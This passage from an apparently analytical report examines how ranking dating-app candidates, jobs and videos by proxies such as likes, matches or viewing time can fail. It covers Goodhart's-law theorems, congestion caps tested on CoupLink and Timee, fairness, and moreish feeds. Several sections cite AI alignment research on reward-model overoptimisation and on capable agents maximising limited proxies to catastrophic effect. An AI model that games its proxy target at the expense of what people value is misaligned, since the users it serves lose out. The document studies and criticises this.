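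A larger pool helps, but slowly. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the expected score of the best of N candidates grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), and the share of the gain that is real equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal. The correlation here is 0.71, so the real share is again one half. With a million candidates, the top score would average 6.9 and the expected G would be 3.4, so making the pool a thousand times larger adds only about 1.1 to G. *Photons = Tokens* calls the rest of the gain "pure gaming", which is misleading here because it comes from luck and nobody has gamed anything.

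Engineers can correct for some of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means shrinking each score according to how noisy it is. Shrinking can change the order only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new member scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and a long-standing member scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. Their expected values of G are 4 / (1 + 3) = 1 and 3 / (1 + 0.5) = 2, so the app should recommend the long-standing member, although the new member has the higher raw score.

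When the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, as assumed here, stricter selection on the proxy never lowers the expected value of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi confirm that this can hold when the error depends on the goal. They call the result "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates falls towards zero. In Daniel's case, the correlation is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.25 among the top one in 1,000.

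### When extreme scores are mostly error

Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but they may be more common on a platform. A bug might count one message hundreds of times, or a fake account with photographs of a model might collect likes from nearly everyone. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large.

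Suppose that in Daniel's example, one profile in 1,000 also has a score inflated for reasons unrelated to how well the person suits him. Suppose too that the inflation is so large and varied that the most inflated profile in the pool always ranks first.

| Candidates | Expected G with normal errors only | Chance that the pool contains an inflated profile | Expected G with inflated profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
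| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

With inflated profiles, Daniel does better choosing from 100 women than from ten, but worse choosing from 1,000 than from either. With 10,000, he does no better than if he picked at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for several distributions, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the goal. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so that the chance of an error above x shrinks only as a power of x, the expected goal rises as selection on the proxy gets stricter, then falls sharply back to its average without selection. If the errors are exponential instead, the expected goal rises and levels off. If the goal and the error both follow power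 laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy remains excellent, because an extreme score then usually means an extremely good candidate.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached similar conclusions without specifying exact distributions. They keep every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. The expected goal falls back to its ordinary average if four conditions hold:

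- The error and the goal are independent.
- The goal has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed.
- The goal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. For some power p above 1, the chance that the goal exceeds t, multiplied by t^p, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t.

If the error instead has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal rises without limit. The tail is light enough if, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 divided by the chance of one above t approaches zero. The error must still be independent of the goal.

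The word "catastrophic" in their title means that selection has become useless, so Daniel does no better than he would with a random choice. For selection to leave him worse off than a random choice would, the errors must be related to the goal. Suppose the people whom the app overrates most are fraudsters, who answer everyone warmly and would be the worst possible partners. Very strong selection would then favour fraudsters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. As selection increases, the expected goal falls without limit. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, the expected goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A light tail therefore doesn't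 guarantee that selection is safe when the error depends on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting too small a fraction of candidates can be counterproductive. Their rough threshold is √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. For a correlation of 0.9 that fraction is nearly half, and for 0.99 it is 14%. A dating app that shows Daniel ten women out of 10,000 selects the top 0.1%. But the warning depends heavily on the distributions. In the example with normal errors, the correlation was only 0.71 and selecting the top 0.1% worked well. When they let the goal follow a power law too, with a lighter tail than the error's, the decline began only at about the top one in four million.

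El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a feed that changes its user's taste. Each item is represented by a number. The feed shows an item, the user asks for a higher or lower one, and the feed adjusts. The user's taste is a blend of a fixed preference and everything the feed has shown so far. They drew 100,000 step sizes for the adjustment and scored each with a test that underestimated how strongly past items shape taste. Test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the step size with the best test score produced a true satisfaction of 986, while the best step size available produced 56,539. Much of this gap comes from their formula for satisfaction, which awards up to 100,000 points for a single near-perfect item, so a few such items can decide the total.

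### When the target leaves out something users value

A target can also fail without any measurement error. An app might predict replies perfectly and still serve Daniel badly if he also cares about something the target leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that can change several features of the world, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one feature only by lowering another. Its target includes only some of the features. They prove that if the system maximises this target and reaches a stable state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its target.

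Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-feature example that fits a dating app well. Let x be how likely the women on Daniel's list are to reply and y how well they suit him, and suppose he values the total, x + y. The list has a fixed number of places, which limits x and y together. Neth sets this limit at 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero. Daniel's best list has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

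Now suppose the app maximises x alone. At first it is below the limit, so it can improve replies without making the women less suitable. Once it reaches the limit, every gain in x reduces y, and the app continues until y is zero and x is about 4.25.

| Starting point | Total at the start | Total when the slack runs out | Total when x reaches its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
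| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

In both rows, Daniel would have been better off if the app had stopped when the slack ran out. Maximising replies alone leaves him worse off than when he began in the row with the better starting list, but slightly better off in the row with the poorer one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that optimisation eventually pushes total value below any given level. This result has two main conditions. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which they express by requiring certain sets of states to be compact. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition if the value of a further unit of each feature, relative to the resources it requires, shrinks towards zero. Second, at least one feature omitted from the measure must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate the model with a feed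 whose designers can measure advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but leave out the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two features are the target.

Neth objects that these conditions do not match the cases people worry about. In the row that starts at 2 and 2, the compactness condition holds and Daniel still gains, because y cannot fall below zero. The condition also excludes situations with a limit to how bad things can get, although maximising a proxy can do harm there too. In another of Neth's examples, omitting a feature is harmless because the limit is x + y ≤ 5, people value x + 2y, and the target is y alone. A unit of y is always worth more than the x it displaces, so the target and the goal reach their maximum at the same point. If a reply were always worth more to Daniel than the suitability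 he gave up for it, he would have no complaint about a ranking by replies. Neth's own analysis starts from the more modest observation that the best feasible state usually keeps some of the omitted features above their minimum, so a system that drives them all to the minimum cannot reach it.

A target that includes every feature can still fail if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant system with a target that rises with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. The paper proves that some targets of this kind lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely, but it does not estimate how common they are. In Daniel's example, moderately wrong weights do little damage. A target of 3x + y, which counts replies three times as heavily as it should, leads to a total of 6.23, about 6% below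 the best possible. The weight on replies would have to be 19 times the weight on suitability before the result was as bad as leaving suitability out.

Another weighting error is to reward a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that can pass through an intermediate state to reach a final one worth a large reward, M, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer credits the intermediate state with only M/20, the agent does best by staying there and collecting M/20 at every step. On a dating app, a couple who leave together would earn the system one large reward, while a user who has a long conversation every week would earn it many small ones. Only a system that plans for its long-run total could favour the conversations for this reason. CoupLink's rule scores each pair separately, so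 it can't hold Daniel back to gain later conversations.

### How far these results reach

The results on heavy tails apply as selection increases without limit, but Daniel's app chooses from the women near him who fit his age range, perhaps a few thousand people. A small pool doesn't by itself prevent the problem, since in the example with inflated scores the expected G roughly halved between 100 and 1,000 candidates. The risk depends on how rare large errors are compared with the size of the pool. The app also shows Daniel a list rather than a single match. If his pool of 1,000 contained one inflated profile and he saw ten women, that profile would take one of the ten places, and he might recognise it as a fake and skip it.

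The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is also doubtful. Suppose the score and the goal are both probabilities, such as the predicted and actual chance that a pair will start a relationship. The app can overestimate an actual chance of 0.95 by at most 0.05, but it can overestimate a chance of 0.01 by up to 0.99. The largest overestimates can therefore occur only among poor pairs, which is the dangerous kind of dependence. However, the results on heavy tails rely on enormous values, which probabilities cannot take.

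Nobody has published the distribution of a dating app's errors. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They still expected optimisation to cause problems, because the errors did not seem to be independent of the goal in practice. They suggested that this could explain why performance had fallen under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments. A dating company could quickly check the tails of its own scores, but to find the distribution of the errors it would also need to know how the pairs turned out.

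Moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy often helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", about agents that receive only limited information about what people want. Under its conditions, there is some proxy that lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the status quo, even though a very capable agent with a similarly limited proxy would cause a catastrophe.

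A proxy can even be a better training signal than the goal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses systems that learn by imitating the recorded choices that ended in success. It gives the ratio between the improvement in the goal from imitating successes on a proxy and the improvement from imitating true successes. The ratio depends on the correlation between how good choices are for the proxy and how good they are for the goal, and on how much the system's choices affect each. Suppose the choice of profiles changes the chance of a long conversation three times as much, in proportion, as it changes the chance of a relationship. If the correlation is 0.5, learning from conversations would increase the chance of a relationship by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as much as learning from relationships would. With a correlation below one third, learning from relationships would be better.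 The formula covers only one round of learning, so the result may not hold over many rounds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on omitted features assume a target that never changes. The two researchers also show that regularly revising the target can keep value rising, if the system changes things slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Companies revise their targets, as Tinder did in July 2026, but revision helps only if someone notices which omitted features are getting worse.

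### How to tell whether a platform has gone too far

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm unless they can describe mathematically how the proxy differs from the goal. They are writing about general-purpose AI, where they fear the harm could be irreversible, and conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation fixed on principle. A dating company is in an easier position, because it can try a stronger ranking for a few months and then withdraw it.

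The clearest test would vary the strength of selection. The company could randomly assign users to lists drawn from the top half, tenth, hundredth or thousandth of scores, then ask everyone six months later whether they were in a relationship with someone they had met through the app. Users in the same city compete for the same people, so it would be safer to assign whole cities to each list. If matches or Sparks kept rising as selection became stricter, while relationships rose and then fell, the company would have found the point where more optimisation hurts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same recommendation in general terms, which is to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide.

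Comparing the current ranking with random recommendations would not be enough. In the example with inflated profiles, choosing from 1,000 women gives Daniel an expected G of 0.8, compared with 0 for a random choice. The ranking would pass the test, even though a pool of 100 would have given him 1.6.

The company would also have to count outcomes per user rather than per match. If a stronger ranking raises a user's matches from 100 to 150 and lowers the share that lead to a date from 2% to 1.5%, the user goes on 2.25 dates instead of two. A weak correlation between scores and dates among the top recommendations would not show harm either, since that also happens in the benign case. It would be more worrying if the pairs with the highest scores led to fewer dates than those just below them.

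A large app could run such a test. If 10% of users in one group were in a relationship after six months and 9% in another, the company would need answers from about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would be harder to get replies from people who have deleted the app, including those who deleted it because they had met someone.

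## What goes wrong when many people are shown the same few candidates?

The examples in the previous section gave Daniel a list as if he were the only man using the app. But a woman who ranks first for Daniel often ranks first for many other men, and she has time to get to know only a few of them. Economists call it congestion when a few people receive more attention than they can respond to. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2019), in *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, note that recommending the most popular film to everyone might be harmless, but recommending the most attractive partner to everyone could be a disaster. Congestion can occur even if an app predicts every match perfectly.

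### Ten men and one popular woman

Suppose an app shows each of ten men one woman a day. Each man has a 0.5 chance of matching with Clara and a 0.3 chance of matching with another woman, whom the app would show only to him. If the app ranks women by predicted matches, it shows Clara to all ten men, and she can expect five matches. If she has time to pursue only one, at most one man gets further than a match.

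| Men who see Clara | Expected matches | Expected matches that a woman pursues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.15 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.20 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

Showing Clara to all ten men produces the most matches, but it is the worst arrangement for the men. Daniel then has a one in ten chance that Clara pursues him, whereas he would have a three in ten chance with Ruth. Hiding Clara from everyone is also a mistake, though a much smaller one.

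A ranking that scores each pair separately cannot find the best arrangement, because the value of showing Clara to Daniel depends on how many other men see her. However, *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* concludes that showing popular people can raise both revenue and matches, as long as those people do not become "out of reach".

### The effective match

To measure congestion on CoupLink, Sekiya and colleagues give a match less weight the more other matches the woman has. They assume that a woman with several matches in a day picks one at random to pursue. They call that match an "effective date", and this report calls it an effective match.

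If Daniel matches with Clara and she has X other matches that day, the chance that she picks him is 1 / (1 + X). When many men each have a small chance of matching with her, X roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. If she gets m matches a day on average, each match then counts for the average of 1 / (1 + X), which is about (1 − e^(−m)) / m.

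| Matches she expects in a day (m) | What each match counts for | Her total in effective matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

If a woman expects m matches in a day, her effective matches total 1 − e^(−m), which is also the chance that she has at least one match that day. Counting effective matches is therefore close to counting the women who have a match. Another man who matches with a woman expecting five gains about 0.20 of an effective match, but the total for everyone rises by less than 0.01 because the other men lose nearly as much as he gains.

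Sekiya and colleagues assumed this discount because it is simple, and they did not observe which matches women pursued. It could be too large, since Clara would probably choose the man she liked best out of five, and the formula leaves out the benefit of that choice. It could also be too small, because the formula treats each day separately, while a woman who took up one new match every day would be talking to seven men by the end of the week. The formula also treats a woman's matches as independent, although they all depend on her logging in. If Ruth logs in half the time and averages 1.5 matches overall, she gets about three when she logs in and none when she doesn't. Her chance of having at least one is then 0.48, well below the 0.78 in the table.

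There is some direct evidence that matches use up attention. *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization* (Rios, Saban and Zheng, 2022) studied an American app with about 800,000 active users. A change in the company's algorithm had given some users more matches for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour, and each additional recent match lowered the chance that a user would like the next profile by at least 3%. *Cupid's Code* (Gilbert, 2022), an earlier account of the work, gives a range of 8% to 15%. At 3% each, five extra matches would make a user about 14% less likely to like someone. That is far smaller than the 80% discount in the table, but the effect on conversations may be larger, since a conversation can take an evening and a like takes only a second.

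### A cap on expected matches

Sekiya and colleagues proposed limiting how many matches any woman can expect in a day. Their method goes through all possible pairs from most to least likely to match, adding the woman to the man's list if he has a free place and she is still below her cap. They prove that this gives the same result as a version of deferred acceptance in which both sides rank each other by the chance of a match. The shortcut is useful because running deferred acceptance itself could take too long for a large membership.

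Limiting the number of men who see each woman would be simpler, but it would ignore how likely those men are to match with her. A woman notices the likes and matches she gets, not how many men the app has shown her to, and 100 men who are likely to match with her take up far more of her time than 100 who aren't.

The researchers compared these methods in a simulation using CoupLink's predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. Each man had a list of 65 women. The figures below are daily averages.

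| Ranking | Likes per woman | Matches per man | Effective matches per man | Men with a match | Women with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By chance of a like | 5.38 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| By chance of a match | 3.69 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 3.57 | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| By chance of a match, at most 140 men per woman | 3.61 | 0.103 | 0.061 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
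| By chance of a match, at most 1.5 expected matches per woman | 3.66 | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Switching the target from likes to matches had by far the largest effect. Likes fell by about a third and matches tripled. Roughly one like in 80 led to a match when candidates were ranked by likes, compared with one in 19 when they were ranked by matches.

The cap on expected matches had a smaller and more debatable effect. Compared with the uncapped ranking by matches, it removed a quarter of all matches but raised effective matches by 8%. More women had a match, but the share of men with one fell by about a fifth. The cap would be a loss if women could pursue every match they got, so the case for it depends on the discount, and nobody has checked whether it is about right.

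The best cap, 1.5 expected matches a day, was also loose. The average woman expected only 0.15 under it, so it affected only women who would otherwise have had at least ten times that average. Tight limits did not help, because they keep many promising pairs from being shown to each other to relieve women who were never overloaded. In a smaller simulated market with 1,000 people on each side and lists of 25, there were 0.231 effective matches per man when each woman could appear on only 25 lists, compared with 0.232 with no limit. Allowing 40 lists raised the figure to 0.244.

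### The test on CoupLink

From 13 to 26 January 2026, CoupLink used the cap of 1.5 in Kanto and kept its existing system in Kansai-Tokai, which includes Osaka, Kyoto and Nagoya. A random number decided which area got the new system. In their public registration of the trial, Sekiya and colleagues planned for 4,438 men and 11,685 women in Kanto, and 2,342 men and 9,122 women in Kansai-Tokai. They used whole regions so that the new lists would not affect men in the comparison group. Their estimates compare the change in each measure in Kanto with the change in Kansai-Tokai over the same period (difference-in-differences).

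As in the simulation, the predicted number of matches fell and the predicted number of effective matches rose. The effects on users' actual behaviour were less clear. Women each received 0.26 more likes a day, but the number of matches did not detectably change. Effective matches rose by 0.002 per man, which was not statistically significant. Women sent slightly fewer messages, and slightly fewer men sent any, but both declines were significant only at the lenient 10% level.

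The researchers then repeated the analysis without the top 0.1% of "receiver-days" (one woman on one day). Before the test, this group received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto, or 46 times the average. CoupLink's ranking by matches had heavily favoured the women in this group, who returned an exceptionally high share of likes, even though their matches led to messages only about a third as often as other women's.

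Without this group, the gain in effective matches was 0.003 per man and became significant at the 5% level. The shares of men and women with a match also rose, though these increases were significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in messages disappeared. Removing the top 0.5% or 1% gave similar results.

This second analysis is weaker evidence than the first. The cap moves recommendations from the most popular women to others, so leaving out the most popular women keeps the matches that the others gained and drops many of those that the popular women lost. That could explain why the estimated change in all matches went from slightly negative to slightly positive, although neither figure was significant. The public registration did not mention the exclusion, and the researchers treat it as a secondary analysis. So few of the most popular women's matches lead to a conversation that there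 is good reason to value them less, but counting conversations for everyone would be a more direct way to do this. Messages did not increase in either analysis.

The experiment covered only two areas, so even the significant results are only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge. A cold week in Tokyo or a local advertising campaign could have changed behaviour only in Kanto, and counting 28 days in each area does not solve that problem. The simulated membership had about 1.6 men for each woman, whereas the registered plan for Kanto had 2.6 women for each man. Fewer men per woman should mean less congestion for a cap to relieve, which may be one reason the effects were small.

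The results support only the conclusion that the cap spread likes more widely and may have given more women a match. The last stage the researchers measured was messages within two weeks, where they found either no change or a small fall. The abstract goes further, presenting the field test as confirming the simulated gains without harm to later engagement.

### More matches from fewer likes

Rios and colleagues had earlier found much larger gains on the American app, where congestion can begin before a match. The app shows most users three profiles a day, and people who have liked them must wait for one of those places. If 30 men like Clara today, she needs ten days to see them all, even if the app shows her nobody else. In the CoupLink simulation, by contrast, a woman who logs in can answer every like. This helps explain why limits on exposure reduced matches on CoupLink but could increase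 them on the American app. Rios and colleagues also simulated simpler rankings for comparison, which produced the most matches when the app showed no profile more than ten times a day and did not show anyone who had more than about five unseen likes.

The researchers' algorithm predicted more accurately who would like whom, accounted for the chance of a returned like and how often people log in, and avoided giving more matches to people who already had many. In simulations it produced 42% more matches than the company's algorithm. About 80% of the gain came from choosing better pairs and 20% from allowing for the effect of recent matches on behaviour, so relieving congestion was only part of the gain.

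The company tried the algorithm in Houston for a week in August 2020, with Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth as the comparison.

| Market | Likes, week before | Likes, test week | Matches, week before | Matches, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

Houston gained about 27 matches a day, or 27%, after adjusting for changes in the other two cities. Gilbert rounds this to "almost 30 percent". Likes in Houston fell by 9%, so a team that judged the algorithm by likes would have dropped it. Matches rose even though business rules let the new algorithm choose only 38% of the profiles freely. A second test, in Austin, also found an increase.

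The increase in matches in Houston doesn't seem to have come from the algorithm using up old likes that were waiting for an answer. Likes from before the test week led to 403 matches, compared with 415 from older likes in the week before, while matches from likes sent and answered within the same week rose from 267 to 436. However, the new algorithm also showed users the people who had liked them much sooner, and some of those likes would have become matches later under the old algorithm. A longer test would show how many of the matches were extra and how many only happened earlier. The experiment measured nothing after the match, so it can't show whether more people talked or met.

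### Putting a price on popularity

Chen and colleagues took a different approach on SweetRing, a Taiwanese dating service with more than three male accounts for every female one. They borrowed an economic model of marriage that gives each potential partner a number called a matching cost. It rises when more people want the same partner and falls when fewer do, until demand and supply balance. The app ranks each woman for Daniel by how much he would like her minus her matching cost for him. If Clara scores 3 and Ruth 2, but their matching costs are 1.5 and 0.2, Ruth ranks higher, with 1.8 to Clara's 1.5.

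A price discourages recommendations gradually, whereas a cap has no effect until a woman reaches it. The price is also lower for a man whom Clara is likely to prefer to his rivals, so he may still see her when others do not. In simulations on SweetRing's data, standard machine-learning methods filled fewer than 30% of recommendation places with different people, while the versions with prices filled more than 60%. The versions with prices also halved the number of rounds of proposals needed before everyone had either found a partner or run out of options.

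The team later tested the idea on a live service. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, reports that it reduced inequality and produced substantially more matched couples than the alternatives. A summary from National Taiwan University, the lead institution, *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023), describes one group of users with the new recommender and two control groups without it. In the first group, the recommendations covered more of the women, and no "superstars" still appeared on very many lists. Men in that group were also the most likely to get a like back after sending one.

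The summary gives the increase in matches as "more than 1.2 times more", which could mean 20% more or more than twice as many. The comparison is also unreliable if the three groups shared the same pool of partners. If fewer treated men pursue Clara, men in the control groups face less competition for her, which would make the new recommender look less effective than it is. If the treated men instead take the attention of women who would have answered men in the control groups, it would look more effective than it is. Regional tests like those on CoupLink and the American app mostly avoid this problem, but they have very few units to compare. Here too, the last stage reported was the match.

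### Popular jobs with few shifts

Congestion is worse when the popular options have few openings. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) examines this on Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts in restaurants, shops and warehouses. A worker saves a type of job as a favourite and gets a notification when the employer posts a shift of that type. Ranking jobs by how likely workers are to save them steers workers towards popular employers, some of whom rarely post shifts. Other employers have unfilled shifts that few workers hear about.

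To solve this, the team adjusted each job's exposure according to how many shifts the employer had recently posted and how many were still unfilled. In simulations, 57.6% of workers looking for a shift found one in each round when the platform ranked jobs by predicted preference. Fixed limits on exposure raised this to 64.2%, and the team's method raised it to 70.0%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from directing workers to jobs with available shifts, in addition to the gain from spreading them out.

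Timee tested the new system in Aomori prefecture from 12 January to 11 February 2026, with nearby Iwate as the comparison. Matches increased while the number of jobs saved as favourites stayed about the same. A match on Timee means that a worker has secured a shift, which is much closer to what the worker wants than a dating-app match is to what a dater wants. But the share of available shifts that workers filled did not detectably change. The researchers suggest that a month was too short, because workers build up their lists of favourites slowly. Like the CoupLink test, this one compared only two areas.

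Workers were also more likely to save a job that the new system showed them, a gain that the simulation had not predicted. This was apparently because the system showed them the same jobs less often. On a dating app, a cap could similarly help men who keep seeing the same popular women, though most apps already avoid showing a profile again after a user skips it.

### Fairness and the number of matches

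Spreading recommendations more evenly is also a question of fairness. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* uses a test from economics called envy-freeness, which here means that no user would prefer another user's chances of appearing on other people's lists. In its simulations, maximising total matches led to a lot of envy. The paper proposes maximising the product of users' expected matches instead of their sum. If one woman expects nine matches and another expects one, the sum is 10 and the product is 9. If they expect five and four, the sum falls to 9 but the product rises to 20. Because a product is small whenever any one number is small, the method favours people with few expected matches. It almost eliminated envy in experiments that included data from a Japanese dating platform, but produced slightly fewer matches in some cases.

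That loss depends on counting every match equally. If Clara can't pursue nine matches, moving four of them to another woman may increase the number that lead to something, and fairness then involves no loss. The effective match accounts for this by giving the most weight to a woman's first match.

Spreading attention can also go too far. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, points out that an app may give some users poor lists to help others, and that those users will notice, because they can see their own list but not the benefit to anyone else. He proposes giving each user the best possible list, given everyone else's lists. This resembles a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In his simulations, the method produced more expected matches than the existing methods he compared it with.

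The conflict can be small, as in the example of the ten men. The arrangement with the most pursued matches shows Clara to only one of them. Each of the other nine has a 0.3 chance with the woman he sees, but would have a 0.375 chance if he were the second man to see Clara. Under Tomita's condition, the app would show her to two men, because a third would gain nothing by joining them, and the total would fall from 3.20 to 3.15. The app could instead show Clara to a different man each day, so that over ten days every man had the same chances and the daily total stayed at 3.20. Real users differ in whom they like and who likes them, so taking turns would rarely give everyone equal chances without lowering the total. Neither method has had a published test on a live platform.

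## Do clicks, likes and viewing time show what users value?

Content feeds have no congestion, so they are a good place to study the simpler problem of whether people's recorded actions show what they value. Every ranking described so far relies to some extent on the assumption that they do, which economists call revealed preference. When Daniel likes a profile, CoupLink's software counts it as a sign that he wants to meet the woman, and when he watches a video for ten minutes, a video app takes it to mean that the video was worth ten minutes.

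Clicks, likes and viewing time don't show what users value when users do things they would rather not do. These measures can also mislead when users choose well, because a recorded choice seldom shows how much someone valued what they chose.

### Watching more than one wants to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

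In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and goes through a feed one item at a time. Each item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. While the reflective side is interested, an item is worth v to it on average. After each item, it remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user then goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. They count only what the reflective side gains as the user's utility.

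On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items and then watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse. This gives two formulas:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective side knows roughly what a visit will be like, so if the expected utility is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose Daniel uses a video app where v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. He wants to watch five videos on a typical evening, and the company tries various changes to his feed.

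| Daniel's feed | Videos he watches | His utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original feed (p = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Moreish videos (p = 0.5) | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still (p = 0.92) | 0 | 0 |
| Better videos instead (p = 0, q = 0.9, v = 3.1) | 10 | 21 |

If the company measures only how much Daniel watches, the first four rows look like steady progress, but then he deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness varies, the user gets zero utility from the feed with the longest sessions. In the last row, Daniel watches more because the videos are better, but the company could not distinguish this feed from a moreish one by session length. He would also watch ten videos on the original feed if p were about 0.83, but his utility would be 5 instead of 21.

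Moreishness can be harmless if it comes with quality. Suppose that catchier videos are also somewhat better, so that v = 3 + p. Daniel's utility then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p increases to 0.55, where he watches about six videos. A company that maximised his viewing would raise p to 0.94, where he would watch nearly 20 videos and gain nothing. Once p passes 0.55, his utility falls as his viewing rises.

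Long sessions can also be worse for the user without any impulsive watching. If Daniel wants to repair a tap, a series of ten videos worth 1.5 each will occupy him for twice as long as five videos worth 3 each but give him half the utility, even though he watches every video on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best feed available, it either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable items.

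Engagement is therefore a good guide when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose p never exceeds a, and the average value of an item is always within b of some figure v₀. Maximising session length then lowers the user's utility by at most 2b × (items watched on the best feed) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a). If a is 0.05, b is 0.1, v₀ is 3 and the user would watch five items on the best feed, the loss is at most 1.2 out of a utility of about 10. A library of recorded lectures might meet these conditions, but an app that offers every kind of short video probably would not.

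A company could find out which kind of content it has with a fairly small survey. If users' satisfaction rises with the length of their visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. It should not aim to minimise how much they overstay, however, because people who never open the app don't overstay.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the problem in their model does not come from greed. They also assume that the reflective side is right. If Daniel plans to watch a lecture but spends a delightful hour on comedy sketches instead, the model could count that hour as a loss, and he might disagree. Experiments give the general idea some support. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people whom researchers induced to stop using social media did not seem less happy,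 and some seemed happier.

### A choice does not show how much it was worth

In Besbes and colleagues' model, users always pick what is best for them at that moment and never act on impulse, but the system records only that they picked something.

The platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody. If p now stands for the share of users who love niche items, each niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to those users and −1 to everyone else. If one user in 1,000 loves niche items, each is worth 999 to that user. Taking neither item and doing something else is worth 0 on average. All these values vary randomly between occasions, so people do not always make the same choice. Engagement is the share of occasions on which the user takes an item.

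If the platform shows two popular items, the user takes one 84.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises that rate by about 15 percentage points, to nearly 100%, for users who love niche items, and lowers it by nine points, to 75.5%, for everyone else. The gain in engagement is no larger if niche lovers value the niche item at 999 than if they value it at 20, because they take it nearly every time in both cases.

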